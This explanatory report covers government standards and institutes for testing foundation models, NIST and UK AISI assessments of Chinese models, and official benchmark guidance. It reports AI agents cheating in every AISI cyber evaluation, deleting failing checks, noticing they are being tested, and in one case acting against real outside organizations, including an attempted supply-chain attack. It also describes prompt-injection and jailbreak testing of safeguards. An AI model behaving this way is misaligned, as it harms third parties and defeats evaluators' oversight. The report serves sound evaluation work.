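# Government standards for evaluating foundation model risk, and when to fix benchmarks

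## Who sets standards for testing foundation models, and what does it mean to fix a benchmark?

Standards for evaluating foundation models are written guidance for developers, testers and officials on how to assess what a large AI model can do and what harm it might cause. Standards bodies write some of them, and the institutes that governments have set up since late 2023 to test advanced AI write others. Most of what these organizations have published so far explains how to run a test well, but not which test to run or what score is acceptable. People still disagree about whether to settle those two questions now or wait until the tests are better.

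A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples, and the term in European Union law is "general-purpose AI model". This generality makes testing hard. A laboratory that certifies smoke detectors knows what they are for, but people may use the same foundation model to draft a lease and to debug a water company's control software, and no one can list every use in advance.

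An evaluation is any procedure for finding out what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what effects it has when people use it. These questions need different procedures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, distinguishes them in *Best Practice*, its guide to automated testing. Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs set tasks. Propensity evaluations measure how likely it is to behave in a certain way. Uplift studies measure whether people do better at a task with an AI system than without one.

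A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The items may be multiple-choice questions or longer tasks, such as finding the flaw in a program, and the result is usually a percentage. Benchmarks may appeal to rule-makers because anyone with access to a rival model can later run the same test on it, often using another model to grade the answers.

### Standards and guidelines

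The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency in the Commerce Department, works with two kinds of standard. The first is physical. NIST sells Standard Reference Materials, which are samples of known composition that laboratories use to check their instruments. The second is documentary, a text that sets out requirements or recommendations, and nearly every "AI standard" is of this kind. A benchmark written into such a text would have features of both. Laboratories would use it much as they use a reference sample, but a model may have been trained on the benchmark.

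A committee makes a documentary standard by consensus. Companies, governments, universities and consumer groups send experts, who draft the text, circulate it, answer the comments and put it to a vote. Consensus means general agreement with no sustained opposition on an important point. It doesn't require unanimity, but it still gives a determined minority considerable room to object. The process is slow, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) plans its projects on tracks of 18 to 36 months.

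An agency's guideline goes through a simpler process. The agency writes a draft, invites comments and decides what to change. For instance, on 24 November 2026 NIST announced a draft guideline on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Anyone may comment on the draft until 22 February 2027, but nobody outside NIST has a vote.

Text can pass from one route to the other because NIST writes early texts, called zero drafts, and offers them to standards committees as a starting point. One of the six task groups in NIST's AI consortium is working on a zero draft for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), according to *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States in ISO. A committee would still have to debate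 and approve that draft before it became a standard.

Neither kind of document has force until a legislature refers to it in a law, a regulator accepts it as proof of compliance, or a buyer writes it into a contract.

### Four things a standard can fix

Suppose a government worries that a foundation model could help a criminal break into a company's computer network, and asks a committee for a standard on that risk. This example and its numbers are invented. The committee could fix four things, each of which would leave testers less freedom than the one before.

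A government standard could define terms without requiring anyone to test anything. It might, for example, define "help with a cyberattack" as assistance that lets a person complete a step of a break-in they could not have completed with a search engine. This would help because, without a shared definition, one developer may count every working piece of attack code while another counts only complete break-ins, and their reports of "low risk" would mean different things.

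The committee could also standardize the method. Testers would have to write down in advance what claim the test is meant to support. They would have to give the model a command line and the usual hacking tools, let it attempt each task ten times, read a sample of the transcripts for signs of cheating, and publish the spread of results along with the average. The International Network uses the word "protocol" for the full set of such procedures, from the format of the prompts to the scoring of the answers. A standard that fixes how people must do and document their work is a process standard. It leaves the choice of tasks to the tester, so two laboratories could both comply while one used easy tasks and the other hard ones, and their scores would not be comparable.

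To solve this problem, the committee could fix the test items. The standard would name a specific set of 200 break-in tasks, version 1.0, ranging from exploiting a weak password to taking over a simulated corporate network. This is a fixed benchmark, meaning a test named in a standard, rule or law so that using another test does not comply. A developer with a better set of tasks would still have to run the official 200. Readers could then compare two models, but the committee would have to amend the standard whenever the tasks became outdated, and developers could train on the tasks if they were public. The committee could instead withhold the items from developers, making it a blind test. The standard would then also have to specify who keeps the items and who may run them.

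The last part of the standard is the pass mark. Suppose a developer may not release a model that solves more than 60 of the 200 tasks without adding certain safeguards. Sixty is then a threshold, the score or quantity at which a duty, a designation or a refusal follows. The threshold's effect depends on the rest of the standard. For example, the same model might solve 48 of the same tasks when it gets one attempt at each, and 74 when any success in ten attempts counts, so the scoring method would determine whether it exceeds the threshold. Somebody also has to justify choosing 60 rather than 40 or 90, by showing that a real criminal starts to get real help at about that score.

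The four do not have to come in this order. A government can require a result without specifying the test, with a rule such as "the model must not give a novice material help with a break-in". This is a performance standard, which sets the result a developer must reach but not how to reach it. People then argue about who judges whether the developer has reached it. A government can also set a threshold without a benchmark, by basing it on something other than a test score, such as the amount of computing used in training.

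Most official guidance deals with vocabulary and method. Under the International Network's guide, which is typical, evaluators first survey the public benchmarks, then choose among them and justify their choice in writing. The dispute over whether it is too early to fix anything is mainly about the test items and the pass mark.

### The bodies and their powers

Of the main bodies in this field, only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to do anything.

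The Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can act through it to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its requirements for tests mostly concern method. The International Network points out that the EU's code of practice for these models requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must be sound for the test as run, carry over to real conditions, and come out the same when another team repeats the work.

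CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its electrical counterpart, are private bodies with something close to that power. The Commission can ask them for a standard and then list the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the law. It may comply in another way, but then it has to prove that it does. A benchmark in such a standard would be less strictly fixed than one in a statute, because a developer could use a different test without breaking the law, though it would lose the presumption.

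ISO writes AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so the standards are labeled ISO/IEC. The members are national standards bodies, each with one vote. Neither ISO nor IEC can enforce its standards, which become binding only through laws and contracts that refer to them.

The UK AI Security Institute is a newer type of government body, housed in the British science and technology ministry. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its staff test models, publish research and release free software for running evaluations. They depend on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models.

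The Institute belongs to the International Network, along with the European Union and the Institute's counterparts in Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. The members founded the group in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and have since renamed it and shifted their focus to the science of measurement. They publish shared advice, including a voluntary guide for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who work for neither the developer nor the user.

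In the United States, standards for testing foundation models are the job of NIST, which is not a regulator. Congress has provided for its computer-security standards to bind federal agencies, but its guidance on AI evaluation binds no developer. Its testing centre is now called CAISSI, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks for it. In the two that affect developers most directly, the centre helps industry develop voluntary standards, and it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in foreign models, coordinates testing with other agencies, and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary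 regulation". The same small office therefore measures risk and argues against foreign rules about it, which is relevant when weighing its opinion on what is ready for a standard.

The centre's independence is also in question. In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A month later, *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story run by PBS News, reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News's version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The draft on uplift studies appeared about two weeks later.

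The director of the National Security Agency determines the one American threshold tied to a capability test, and NIST has only a consulting role. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Donald Trump told several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The framework is voluntary for developers, and the order rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence for new models.

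### The American centre's three names

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as a break with regulation: "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The centre stayed inside NIST.

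CAISI became CAISSI in autumn 2026, almost certainly because of an executive order on terminology. On 29 September Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". NIST complied quickly. Its topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* and shows a revision on 30 September. By 12 October Reuters was using the name CAISSI. The change didn't require amending a statute, because the centre had none. As late as June, a House committee was advancing a bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", so somebody must also have decided to reword the name, probably in the two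 weeks after the order.

The name change added no new powers. The six tasks on NIST's page match those in the 2025 statement, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory are now to NIST staff.

The order gives SI the definition that a federal statute already gives AI, which covers ordinary systems for making predictions, recommendations or decisions. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a machine intellect that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that several departments' websites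 still used both terms side by side. On NIST's websites, the AI Risk Management Framework keeps its name under the heading "Super intelligence", and assessments from before the change still carry the name CAISI. "SI-driven uplift", in the title of the November draft, is what NIST would have called AI-driven uplift in August.

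## What do government institutes do when they test a model?

The American centre and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) depend on voluntary agreements to test unreleased models. The centre's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The centre has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day.

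### How the testers get access

In slides for an outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) outlined what these agreements allow. The centre gets access to a model before and after its release. The developer waives its terms of service so testers can jailbreak the model (use prompts designed to get around its safeguards). The two sides share the results in confidence, and the developer can use them to strengthen those safeguards.

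Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to write attack code will do badly on a hacking test even if it could write the code, and the testers want to know what it could do for someone who got past the refusal.

Testers have two layers of protection to remove. System-level safeguards are filters the developer runs around the model to screen its inputs and outputs. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, CAISI also tested three American models: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It measured their capabilities with the filters switched off but the trained refusals still in place, so their scores could still be too low if a model refused some tasks it was able to do.

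Institutes can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer, because the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download and run them. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. Because CAISI didn't use Z.ai's service, the company had no chance to see the private test items.

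Officials from other agencies may take part in testing. The centre chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members come from the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. These agencies know things about weapons and intelligence that a measurement agency doesn't. The May agreements also allow for testing in classified settings. According to NIST, the centre gets access to private benchmarks through research agreements with groups such as METR, RAND and SecureBio.

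### DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026

The centre's published reports go beyond the national security risks in its remit to cover mathematics and software engineering, because the centre also has to track competition with China. But the 2026 reports on DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no score for how much a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Developers couldn't see the items in two of the benchmarks. One was PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that its owner describes as "semi-private" because a few outside parties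 may have seen them.

CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and first reproduced the company's own score on a public science test to check that it had installed the model correctly. For tasks with many steps, it ran the model inside a standard agent program from Inspect, the free testing software that AISI wrote. It also capped how much text each model could read and write per task, since a model with a higher limit can try more things.

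CAISI then combined the scores with a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid of results, and CAISI reports the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. That gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task where DeepSeek's model had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

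On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was level with models only about two months old. Both estimates are based on real test scores, and they differ largely because of the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI had committed to its set beforehand. DeepSeek's model did worse on several tests that the company had left out, including both private ones.

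CAISI's figure also depends on its choice of weights. CAISI weighted the five areas equally, so competition mathematics counted as much as hacking. That is reasonable for a general comparison between two countries' models, but an official worried about cyberattacks would want hacking to count for more.

### GLM-5.2 and the changing set of tests

Two months later, CAISI calculated a separate cyber score in its report on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June 2026. CAISI rated the model's overall ability on par with that of a US model from December 2025 and its cyber ability on par with that of one from February 2026, a lag of about six months overall and four months in cyber.

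CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its tests, without giving a reason, and added ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. In ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and must build the most powerful attack it can from each. The table combines scores from the two reports, in per cent.

| Test | Task | Items | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
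|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from known browser flaws | Public | not run | 21.4 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | Public | 32 (estimated) | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | Private | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | Public | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 46 | not run | 79 |
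| FrontierScience | Answer expert science questions | Public | 73.5 | 74.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate science questions | Public | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | Public | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve school competition mathematics | Public | 96.4 | 95.5 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | Public | 95.7 | 97.8 | 98.7 |

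The models score almost the same on the three mathematics tests. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 leads both Chinese models by more than 34 points, but on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, it leads by only 6 or 7. GPT-5.5 also leads by more than 30 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public too, so the smaller gap on SWE-Bench Verified is not clear evidence that the Chinese models had seen its items in training. The length and difficulty of the tasks may matter as much as whether they are public.

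By July 2026, CAISI had dropped six older tests from its main table, though old results on them still feed into its combined scores. It lists these tests as "historical": Cybench and CVE-Bench for cyber, Breakpoint for software, and Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU for knowledge. CAISI had described all six in its first DeepSeek report, in September 2025. A rule that fixed its tests that autumn would have stopped matching CAISI's own practice within ten months.

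The subjects of the reports have also changed. In 2025, CAISI examined DeepSeek's performance, cost, security and adoption, as well as political censorship in its answers. In its next report, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber, software, science and mathematics. The May 2026 report covered capabilities and cost. In July, the centre returned to security and added tests of safeguards.

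These newer tests are mostly private. In HijackEval, a model works as an office assistant with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in one of them. CAISI tried 31 published attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that invents new attacks and adapts them to the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American models. NIST had warned in March that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt.

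Two tests of the model's cyber safeguards also produced different results. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a published jailbreak. The testers then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building working attacks but don't state a criminal motive. It never refused, in runs of up to 300 messages. The first set alone would make the safeguards look effective against misuse, but the second seems closer to what a competent attacker would do, since an attacker has no reason to say what the code is for.

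GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. The graders checked whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. A fluent but useless answer could therefore count against a model as much as a dangerous one. CAISI added that all of these results understate how easy misuse is, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

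### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released the next version, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026, according to NIST. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and ranked the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In their own simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

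Japan's AI Safety Institute also examined the model and reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to a news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Two governments and a rival company had studied the model within eleven weeks of its release. Anyone with the weights can run such studies, so claims about open-weight models are easier to check than claims about closed ones.

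### How the UK institute works

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) said in October 2024 that in its first year it chose to test systems likely to match or beat the best general-purpose models then available. It tests models before and after release.

Some of AISI's tests are private, including question sets it wrote in chemistry and biology. These cover general knowledge, experimental design and laboratory techniques, and AISI also gave them to human experts for comparison. The experts averaged 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. A model first beat the biology PhD holders in 2024, and later models have far outscored them. These scores show that a model knows more than a specialist can recall, but measuring how much that knowledge would help a person doing laboratory work requires an uplift study.

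AISI uses two kinds of cyber test. Narrow tasks check single skills at four levels of difficulty. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

AISI often publishes results for American models, while the US centre mostly includes those models as comparisons in reports about Chinese ones. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, the model solved 71.4 per cent of the hardest narrow tasks and completed the range "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Today. Claude Mythos Preview had solved 68.6 per cent of the same tasks. No model completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control equipment.

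Several of AISI's findings in 2026 were about the tests themselves. The institute showed that raising a test's computing limit changes both the measured capability and how fast the best models seem to improve. In July it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. By late September, it had disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had acted against real people and organizations outside the test. It later examined why one of them, Claude Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on). AISI has since changed the security of its testing environment and says some of the work remains.

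On 12 October 2026 AISI published a statement, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) described it as technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. AISI says the statement names the practices that developers need most urgently and explains how the institute will work with industry to develop them. So almost three years after it started testing, AISI still considered some of the basic methods unfinished. That supports caution about settling on a fixed test, but it also supports developing the methods soon.

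### When two institutes run the same test

Governments can find out how stable a result is by having more than one institute produce it. The UK and US institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. The International Network then tried this with a larger group, and in July 2025 AISI reported on a joint exercise in which members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The stated aim was to improve the methods for testing agents. The members have since turned to written advice. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced the first of it, a list of points of agreement, in February.

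Published numbers on how far institutes differ come from individual models that more than one of them has tested. The clearest case is GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. UK AISI and CAISI worked together on Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2, included for comparison, scored 24 per cent. CAISI's own report, released six days before the joint one, had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on the same test, with a standard error of 0.9.

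Neither report explains the difference. It may come from the settings, because CAISI had rewritten ExploitBench to run in Inspect, and small choices like this are known to change scores. For example, CAISI gets lower results than other evaluators on SWE-Bench Verified, and thinks the likely causes are its prompt, its agent program and its limits on text. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

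A gap of two or three points hardly matters for ranking models when Claude Mythos Preview scores 57.2 per cent, but it would matter for a pass mark. If a law had set the limit at 23 per cent, GLM-5.2 would have been under it in one official report and over it in another.

The institutes' estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones are closer than they appear, because they don't all cover the same areas. Britain's AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind in cyber. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind on average across five areas. CAISI did measure cyber separately for GLM-5.2, and its estimate of about four months is within AISI's range.

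Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, and said that this made the estimate less certain. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They noted that the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the target.

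### Who sees the results, and what they are for

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Only a handful are public. Developers receive the results on their own models in confidence, and the TRAINS Taskforce passes findings to national security agencies. Outsiders therefore know the centre's work mainly from its reports on Chinese open-weight models, because it can test those models and write about them without anyone's permission. As of early December 2026, the latest assessment on NIST's list of updates was of GLM-5.3.

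Officials describe modest uses for these tests. CAISI hopes that developers will improve their products voluntarily and that the government will understand what the models can do. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's findings help companies strengthen safeguards and consider risk when deciding on a release. A developer that learns of a weakness before launch can fix it. This is probably the most useful result of testing, but also the hardest for outsiders to verify, because the developer's exchange with the institute is confidential.

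Neither institute's tests certify or license a model. None of the six tasks that NIST lists for CAISI includes approving a release, and the three 2026 reports described here set no pass mark. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with building cyberattacks, but this triggered no automatic action. The model had already been available for a month, and a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. By contrast, the classified cyber benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is meant to have a threshold.

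A result could still cost a developer money if a buyer relies on it. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when the government buys AI for its USAi service. For those purchases, someone has to decide which scores are good enough.

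## What does official guidance tell evaluators to do with benchmarks?

Two documents contain most of the official advice on testing models with benchmarks. NIST published AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as a draft in January 2026, and the International Network completed its *Best Practice* guide in July. Both advise evaluators to state the objective, define what to measure, choose a benchmark, design the test, run it and check it for faults. The NIST draft also covers analysing and reporting the results. Both documents are voluntary, and neither requires a particular benchmark or a minimum score.

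NIST's notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces a draft intended mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. The draft covers only automated benchmark evaluations, in which a program or another model grades the answers. NIST accepts that these tests can't serve every purpose, but thinks they may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources.

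### The status of AI 800-2

AI 800-2 is still a draft. Its comment period closed on 31 March 2026, and in early December NIST's list of updates on the centre's work showed no final version, renumbering or withdrawal.

The number AI 800-2 may well change, because NIST has started a new series, SP 2400, for its guidance on what it now calls SI. For example, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning was AI 100-2, and the new draft edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is SP 2400-102. By the same pattern AI 800-2 would become SP 2400-802, but this is a guess, because NIST gave the number SP 2400-801 to its new draft on uplift studies, whereas AI 800-1 was a draft on managing the risk of misuse.

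The International Network built its guide on AI 800-2, an unfinished American document, and refers evaluators to it for detail at nearly every step. In December 2025 the American centre hosted the Network's members in San Diego to discuss automated testing. NIST said that the points of agreement the Network published in February reflected many of the centre's efforts, including AI 800-2. The agreement between the two documents is therefore weak evidence that ten governments reached the same view independently.

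### Deciding what to measure

Under both documents, an evaluator has to start by writing down the purpose of the evaluation, before choosing any test, because the tasks and scoring depend on it. For example, finding out whether a model could help a criminal break into a company's network requires different tasks and scoring from comparing products for a buyer.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes advice from a paper that France's national institute for AI evaluation wrote for the Network. The paper advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. Evaluators who do this have to think about what score would matter, but they still choose the number themselves.

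The International Network next tells evaluators to define the measurement construct, which is the specific ability the test is supposed to measure. They should define it precisely, say what they have left out, and measure its parts separately. For example, breaking into a computer network includes finding a flaw, writing code that exploits it, and moving through the network unnoticed. If one score covers all of these, a low result won't show which part the model failed at.

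The evaluator must then argue in writing for the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property it is said to measure. The argument must explain why the tasks and scoring suit the definition, compare the benchmark with similar ones and acknowledge its limits. Nobody has to approve the argument.

The guidance also leaves the choice of benchmark to evaluators. They should read some of the items and check that the benchmark has many varied items that are neither too easy nor too hard for the models being tested. They should also consider whether the model may have seen the items in training (contamination) and whether the top models all score about the same (saturation). Published results from others on the same benchmark are useful because evaluators can check their own results against them.

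The Network also warns that automatic grading can influence what evaluators choose to measure. A program can easily check whether a model obtained a secret file, but scoring whether a real company would have noticed the intrusion is harder. An evaluator who wants easy grading will be tempted to choose the first kind of task, even if the second is closer to the risk. The Network therefore wants evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate grading, and to compare a sample of the automatic grades with human ones.

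### The same prompt or the best prompt?

The next step is to design the protocol. AI 800-2 gives four principles for this: comparability, external validity (resemblance to real use), cost control and performance optimization. Performance optimization is NIST's name for elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. The Network keeps the other three principles and makes elicitation a separate step.

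Comparability and elicitation conflict as soon as the evaluator writes a prompt. Suppose models A and B attempt the same break-in tasks with one standard prompt. A solves 60 per cent and B solves 45 per cent. The evaluator reads B's transcripts, finds that B kept stopping to ask for permission, and adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to carry on. With the new prompt, B solves 58 per cent and A still solves 60 per cent.

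These numbers are invented, but the problem is common. For example, GLM-5.2 did worse in mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that the model's developer recommends.

The first pair of scores shows how the models respond to one prompt. The second pair is a better guide to what a determined criminal could get out of B, since a criminal would also rewrite the prompt. But the evaluator may have missed a sentence that would help A too.

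The Network advises evaluators to always grade every model's answers by the same criteria, but to decide how far to standardize prompts and settings based on what they want to know. They should hold a prompt constant if they want to know how well that particular prompt works. If they want to know what each model can do, they should look for the prompt that suits it, because they can learn little about a model's abilities from a prompt that works badly on it.

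This is sensible advice for a single study, but it is less helpful to a committee that wants to fix a benchmark. If the committee fixes the prompt along with the items, the scores will be comparable but may understate the risk from some models. If evaluators can tune the prompt, the score will depend partly on their skill and patience. The committee could compromise by giving every model the same number of hours of tuning or the same computing budget, though the Network doesn't require this.

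It does have rules about how to tune. Evaluators should divide the items into three sets with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 per cent, which they don't look at until the tuning is over

Evaluators who tune prompts on the same items they report end up choosing the prompt that happened to do well on those items. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The percentages are rules of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large benchmark can tune on a smaller share of it.

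Evaluators must also record what they tried, what they discarded and why. The record should cover how much reasoning the model could do before answering, which company hosted it, and whether its safeguards were on. But evaluators decide for themselves when to stop tuning, which matters because AISI has shown that a model's measured ability can rise with the amount of computing used.

### Running the test and finding its faults

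Official advice is most specific about the practical work, where mistakes are easier to identify. Evaluators should number each version of the test so that readers can tell which one produced a result. They should start with a small run to catch errors before paying for a full one. The Network recommends standard software such as AISI's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot. It also tells evaluators to keep full logs, including the model's inputs and outputs and the record of any model that graded the outputs.

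Evaluators then look for faults in the test, and should keep looking while it runs. One fault is cheating, where a model may look up the answers online, delete a check that its program fails, or find a solution file that someone left in the test environment. They can reduce cheating by cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it, and by using another model to scan the transcripts. They should check a sample of that model's findings by hand.

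A model may also behave differently because something in the prompt suggests that it's being tested. Evaluators should report any mention of this in the model's transcript. But a model may detect the test without mentioning it, and the Network says that measuring this unspoken awareness is still an open research problem.

Finally, the model may be faulty. A hosting company may run a compressed version or set it up badly, and evaluators can't tell this from an average score. The Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. This check is useful, but it could bias results toward the developer's figures, because evaluators will look for a bug when a score is surprisingly low but may stop looking once it matches, even if the developer's figure is too high.

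The Network tells evaluators to document each problem they find and consider rerunning part of the test, but it doesn't say how to score a task on which the model cheated. A standard with a threshold would need a rule for this, especially since AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

The Network's guide does not cover how to interpret results or how to test agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Many of the cyber tests that governments care about are tests of agents. The Network says that much of its advice applies to agents anyway, and AISI reports that the members will give agents particular attention in their next guidance.

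### What a score of 70 per cent means

NIST deals with analysis in AI 800-2 and, in more detail, in AI 800-3, a statistical report that it published in final form in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), as AI 800-3 is titled, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential similar items, including ones nobody has written yet.

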